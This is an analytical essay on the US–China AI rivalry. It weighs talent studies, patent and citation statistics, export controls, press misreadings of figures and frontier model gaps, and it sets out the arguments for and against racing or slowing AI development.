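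In *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang find that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, China's share of these researchers rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

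"Elite" here means having a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference and one of the 44 Tsinghua venues. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that the 2025 conference had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of these authors, about 40%, through OpenReview, the submissions website where researchers enter their own education and jobs. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more fully, the results will somewhat overstate that country's share.

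Between 2022 and 2025, the share of the group with a first degree from China rose from 46% to 57%, and the share of those graduates working in China rose from 57% to 69%, 凤凰网 reports. Researchers who were educated in China and work there therefore grew from 26% of the whole group to 39%. About half of that increase came from China educating more of the researchers, and half from more of them staying. The figures also imply that nearly all the elite researchers working in China took their first degree there. Only about a third of those working in the United States took their first degree in that country, since US graduates are 13% of the group and 89% of them stay.

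The Carnegie study and the AI 2000 ranking measure different things, so the study does not show that the ranking was wrong. A NeurIPS author needs one accepted paper in one year, while a place on AI 2000 requires one of the top 100 citation scores in a subfield over ten years. The Carnegie measure is more like the count of high-level papers, and it reflects change much faster. Many of the Chinese authors of 2025 have not had time to build up the citations needed for a place on AI 2000.

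Broader counts of AI researchers contradict each other. Stanford HAI finds that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, although the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017. The research-data company Digital Science, quoted by 凤凰网, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The gap is too wide to be sampling error, so the two sources must define an AI researcher differently.

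Publication records also miss people whose employers keep their work private, and those people may have different backgrounds from conference authors. In an analysis by *The Economist*, also quoted by 凤凰网, only 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

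## What the figures are used to argue about US–China competition

### Export controls in the decade report

The Tsinghua–AMiner report draws political conclusions from its figures. On pages 219 to 222, it reviews the limits that the United States and China had put on technology exports. In November 2018, the US Commerce Department published a framework for export controls that listed 11 areas of AI, including neural networks, computer vision and AI chips. In October 2019, the department added eight Chinese computer-vision companies to its Entity List, so they need a licence to buy American technology. In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's US business, China added speech synthesis, personalised recommendation and other technologies to its own list of restricted exports.

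The comparison in this discussion puts China ahead in computer vision, speech recognition and language processing. The team attributes these strengths partly to the home market, which supplies users and data that foreign companies cannot match. Tencent, for example, can collect Chinese speech from more than a billion monthly WeChat users.

The team finds that Chinese research depends heavily on the United States. Among China's "distinguished scholars" who work with foreign partners, about 62.3% work with Americans and 14.7% with partners in Britain, the next most common country. The percentages for the five leading partner countries add up to more than 100, so some scholars must work with several countries. The team warns of the harm to Chinese research and training but does not estimate the harm to the United States.

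### How the press changed the findings

State media gave more prominence to the patents. CGTN opened with the 74.7% share and wrote that China "leads the world in scientific research output" in more than ten subfields, including language processing, chips and machine learning. The Chinese text places China "close behind the United States" (紧随美国之后) and "in the world's front ranks" (居于世界前列) in those subfields. CGTN left out the first phrase and turned the second into a claim of leadership. It also omitted multimedia and the internet of things, the two subfields in which the report ranks China first. This may have been careless translation, since the same article gives the American lead in scholars. Zhang translated the finding accurately in China Daily, placing China "among global front-runners". CnTechPost reported only the patents.

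In April 2025, the newsletter China Innovation Watch stated in *China AI startups lead global patent race* (2025) that China "now owns 74.7% of global AI patents", without naming a source. Other figures available at the time were lower. WIPO (2024) attributed more than 38,000 of 54,000 generative AI inventions to China, about 70%, and finews.asia's *China Holds Almost All the World's AI Patents* gave almost 70% of the patents granted in 2023, despite its headline. The newsletter therefore probably reused the report's 2020 figure. If so, it presented a share of applications published by August 2020 as a share of patents owned in 2025.

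The newsletter altered other statistics in similar ways. WIPO's ratio of six Chinese inventions to one American applies to generative AI, but the newsletter applied it to AI as a whole. It also reported a 63% jump in applications in 2023. That figure probably comes from a 2024 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* reports a rise of almost 63% in patents granted between 2021 and 2022.

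American policy documents seem to seldom cite the decade report, relying instead on similar statistics from other sources. NSCAI (2021), the final report of a US national commission on AI and security, noted that observers frequently name China as the leader in domestic AI patent filings. Stanford's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) left national patent shares out of its main text because only 8% of the patent records for 2020 included a country or region. It did report shares of conference paper citations, with the United States at 40.1% in 2020 and China at 11.8%. Five years later the index included patent shares, and Wilkins, in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, cited China's 74% share of AI patents granted in 2024 as evidence that China was taking the lead.

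### From patents to a Chinese lead

The argument from patents runs as follows:

1. China files most of the world's AI patent applications.
2. Patent filings track invention.
3. Invention tracks AI capability.
4. Therefore China leads in AI capability.

The first premise is sound for the 2010s, however the Tsinghua team assigned applications to countries. The second is partly true. Subsidies have rewarded filing for its own sake, but Chinese patents have also improved. Fortune (2026) describes a study that searched patents in critical technologies for "disruptive" technical language. The share of Chinese patents with such language rose from under 2% in the early 1990s to 16% in 2022, close to the American share of about 20%. But wording is an indirect sign of originality, and applicants can imitate it.

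The third premise is much weaker, because Canon's imaging patents and State Grid's patents on AI for power networks and wind farms are weak evidence of a country's ability to build a leading language model.

Companies that do build such models may file very few patent applications. According to China Innovation Watch, DeepSeek had four granted patents and ten pending applications in China in 2025, the year its R1 model briefly matched the best American one. DeepSeek published the model for anyone to download. OpenAI mostly keeps its methods secret. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* explains that the company's few patents cover product features such as image generation and text editing, not the basic design of its models. A patent count misses the results of both open publication and trade secrecy.

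ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, sums up the objection in Axios' *Patent applications from Chinese inventors pass U.S. for first time* (2024): "Patents are an output, not an outcome."

Defenders of the argument can reply that AI capability includes more than language models. One expert told ITIF that Chinese strategy favours specialised AI for manufacturing and raw materials over general-purpose systems. If so, patents on power grids are evidence of the kind of progress China wants. Stanford data reported by Wilkins also show that China installs industrial robots at almost nine times the American rate. This reply supports the narrower conclusion that China probably leads in applying AI to industry. The robots are better evidence for that than the patents, because a company can patent a method and never use it.

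Even low-quality patents can matter in large numbers, because every published Chinese application adds to the earlier work that American applicants must show their inventions differ from. ITIF considers this a growing problem for American inventors.

### From citations to an American lead

The rival argument has the same form:

1. The United States has most of the world's most-cited AI researchers.
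2. Past citations track present capability.
3. Therefore the United States leads in AI capability.

The first premise is true of AI 2000 if "has" means "employs". Stanford's data on conference citations for 2020, which come from a different database, also show a large American lead.

The second premise is true only if the ability to use an idea stays in the country where it was published, but two Chinese companies have built products on research that contributed to American citation totals. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, who were advisers on the decade report, founded Zhipu AI, whose language models use the transformer, a design that Google scientists published in 2017. Yang Zhilin, a co-founder of Moonshot AI, studied at Tsinghua and took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. During internships at Meta and Google he co-wrote two widely cited papers, one on helping models retain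 information from longer texts. Moonshot then specialised in long texts.

Citations take time to accumulate, and secret work receives none, so one country could overtake another in AI capability well before a ten-year citation ranking showed any change.

American citations partly reflect the work of companies that build AI systems. In generative AI, ITIF reports nearly equal numbers of publications in 2023, about 12,450 from China and 12,030 from the United States. Yet American organisations took five of the top ten places for highly cited work, and Chinese organisations took one. The leading Chinese publishers were all universities or research institutes, whereas the American ones included companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. The United States also produced 61 notable machine-learning models that year, compared with China's 15.

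Citations correctly indicated the American lead in 2023, but they don't necessarily show who will lead in the future, because the strengths behind that lead may become less important. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against fixating on those strengths and ignoring how China will use its own as the technology changes.

### From joint research to the cost of restrictions

A third argument draws on the figures for joint research:

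1. The American and Chinese research systems depend on each other.
2. Restrictions reduce the exchange between them.
3. Each side loses when exchange falls.
4. Therefore restrictions cost both countries.

The first premise is true, but the dependence is unequal. Joint papers make up a larger share of China's high-level papers than of American ones, and the patent citations that Fang and colleagues studied also show greater dependence on China's side, though the United States depends on China more for people.

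Whether the second premise holds depends on the restriction. A visa refusal can end a collaboration, but two professors can still write a paper together under a ban on chip sales, even if the Chinese professor has less computing power for experiments. The counts of joint papers are therefore relevant to limits on travel, study and collaboration, but have little bearing on chip controls, which have become the main issue in the dispute.

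Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not settle the policy question. A government may accept a loss if it expects its rival to lose more, or if it values the security gain. Supporters of controls can cite the unequal dependence as a reason to expect China to lose more. Opponents can answer that pressure speeds up China's search for substitutes. The think tank ITIF calls the controls counterproductive for this reason in the summary of its study *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024). Some of the experts it interviewed disagreed and thought the controls were holding back Chinese developers in the short term.

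### Two assessments of China's prospects

ITIF considers it "only a matter of time" before China catches up with the United States, if not overtakes it. Its researchers interviewed experts, studied Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and compared data on research, patents, talent and infrastructure. They accept that China's patents are weaker on average. Only 4% of AI patents first filed in China were also filed elsewhere, compared with 32% of those first filed in the United States.

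The forecast relies more on the performance of Chinese models. On SuperCLUE, a test of Chinese-language ability, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 79 points to 73 in April 2024, and by 81 to 77 in June. That is fast progress, but over only two months and in the language for which Chinese developers have the most data.

Recorded Future (2025), a security-intelligence company, is more sceptical, judging that China is unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, the Chinese government's target date for world leadership. The company based this mainly on funding, regulation, talent, the spread of the technology, model performance and computing power, rather than on patents or citations.

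The two forecasts can both be right, because ITIF sets no date. They differ more in the weight they give to American advantages. ITIF counted about $605 billion of investment in American AI companies between 2014 and 2024, and $86 billion in Chinese ones. But it also cites research that found $184 billion of Chinese government venture capital had gone to AI companies since 2000, so comparisons of private money alone understate China's resources.

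Computing power is harder to replace. ITIF cites a study in which 17 of 20 Chinese language models had been trained on Nvidia chips. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a 2026 report for companies, calls hardware "the clearest U.S. advantage", though it says China is gaining an edge in energy, which data centres need a lot of. Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) lists dependence on foreign technology among the main limits on Chinese innovation.

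The Tsinghua counts barely measure a country's access to chips. They include papers from three chip conferences and probably some patents on AI chips, but a country can publish excellent chip research without being able to manufacture the chips or buy enough of them.

### Frontier models in late 2026

In December 2026 the strongest public AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the American ones.

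The gap between the top American and Chinese models has been small for almost two years. Stanford's index, as quoted by Wilkins, put the American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers. Leading models score about 1,500, so 2.7% is roughly 40 points. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 40-point lead means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 56% of the time.

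If "capability" means the best available model, these results contradict the argument from patents. They are consistent with the argument from citations that the United States is ahead, but they suggest a smaller lead. The United States had more than six times as many AI 2000 places as China, but its models are only months ahead.

Ranking two countries correctly is also weak evidence that an indicator works. The United States led China in private investment, computing power and number of AI companies too, so the result does not show which indicator matters. A proper test would check how well the 2020 patent figures and citation figures for many countries each predicted model performance several years later. Both counts are somewhat informative when other countries are included, since each put the United States and China in the top two places, ahead of Japan and Germany, and the United States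 and China now produce the leading models. Neither count indicated that Chinese companies would lead in open-weight models, which depends largely on business strategy.

### From a close rival to a race

People who believe that China is close often conclude that the United States cannot afford to slow down its AI development. That conclusion requires several more premises:

1. Falling behind would do serious and lasting harm.
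2. China would not slow down too, even under an agreement.
3. An American slowdown would therefore make it much more likely that China takes the lead.
4. The expected harm from this is greater than the expected harm that a slowdown would prevent, such as accidents with poorly tested systems.

The last premise can be written as an inequality. Let *q* be the increase in the chance of losing the lead, *L* the harm from losing it, *r* the reduction in the chance of a serious accident and *A* the harm from that accident. Slowing down is the worse choice if

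*q* × *L* > *r* × *A*

Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of losing the lead by 20 percentage points and lowers the chance of an accident by 5. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if an accident would be more than four times as harmful as losing the lead. Patent and scholar counts give a rough idea of how close China is, so they are weak evidence of how much a slowdown would raise the chance of losing the lead. They don't show how much it would lower the chance of an accident, how harmful either outcome would be, or whether China would keep an agreement.

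Supporters of racing have serious reasons for each premise. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that will shape the balance of power "for decades". If AI systems speed up AI research, even a lead of a few months could grow into a large one. An agreement would be hard to enforce, because a government can hide a training run more easily than a missile site. Some supporters also think speed can improve safety, since a developer with a comfortable lead can take time to test without being overtaken.

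Opponents question whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If he is right, China might accept limits on the most advanced systems with little effect on its plans. However, policymakers do not speak for every company, and the head of Zhipu AI has made general intelligence his company's stated goal.

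Opponents also doubt that a lead would last. Williams (2025) wants the United States to outcompete China and sees global dominance at stake, but compares AI to electricity and the internet, which spread around the world. If AI spreads the same way, a lead of a few months may be worth less than supporters of racing assume. And if Chinese developers learn a great deal from American work, an American slowdown would slow them too, which would reduce *q*.

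Supporters and opponents of racing both use the narrow gap between the US and China to argue their case. Supporters argue that the US could lose its lead if it paused at all. Opponents answer that both countries have reason to want an agreement, because neither can be sure of winning. Supporters can reply that a close contest also makes cheating on an agreement more tempting.

The answer may also depend on how long the slowdown is. With a lead of several months, an American company could delay a release by a few weeks for extra testing and probably stay ahead. A year's pause would probably give up the lead, unless Chinese developers also paused or relied on American progress to make their own.
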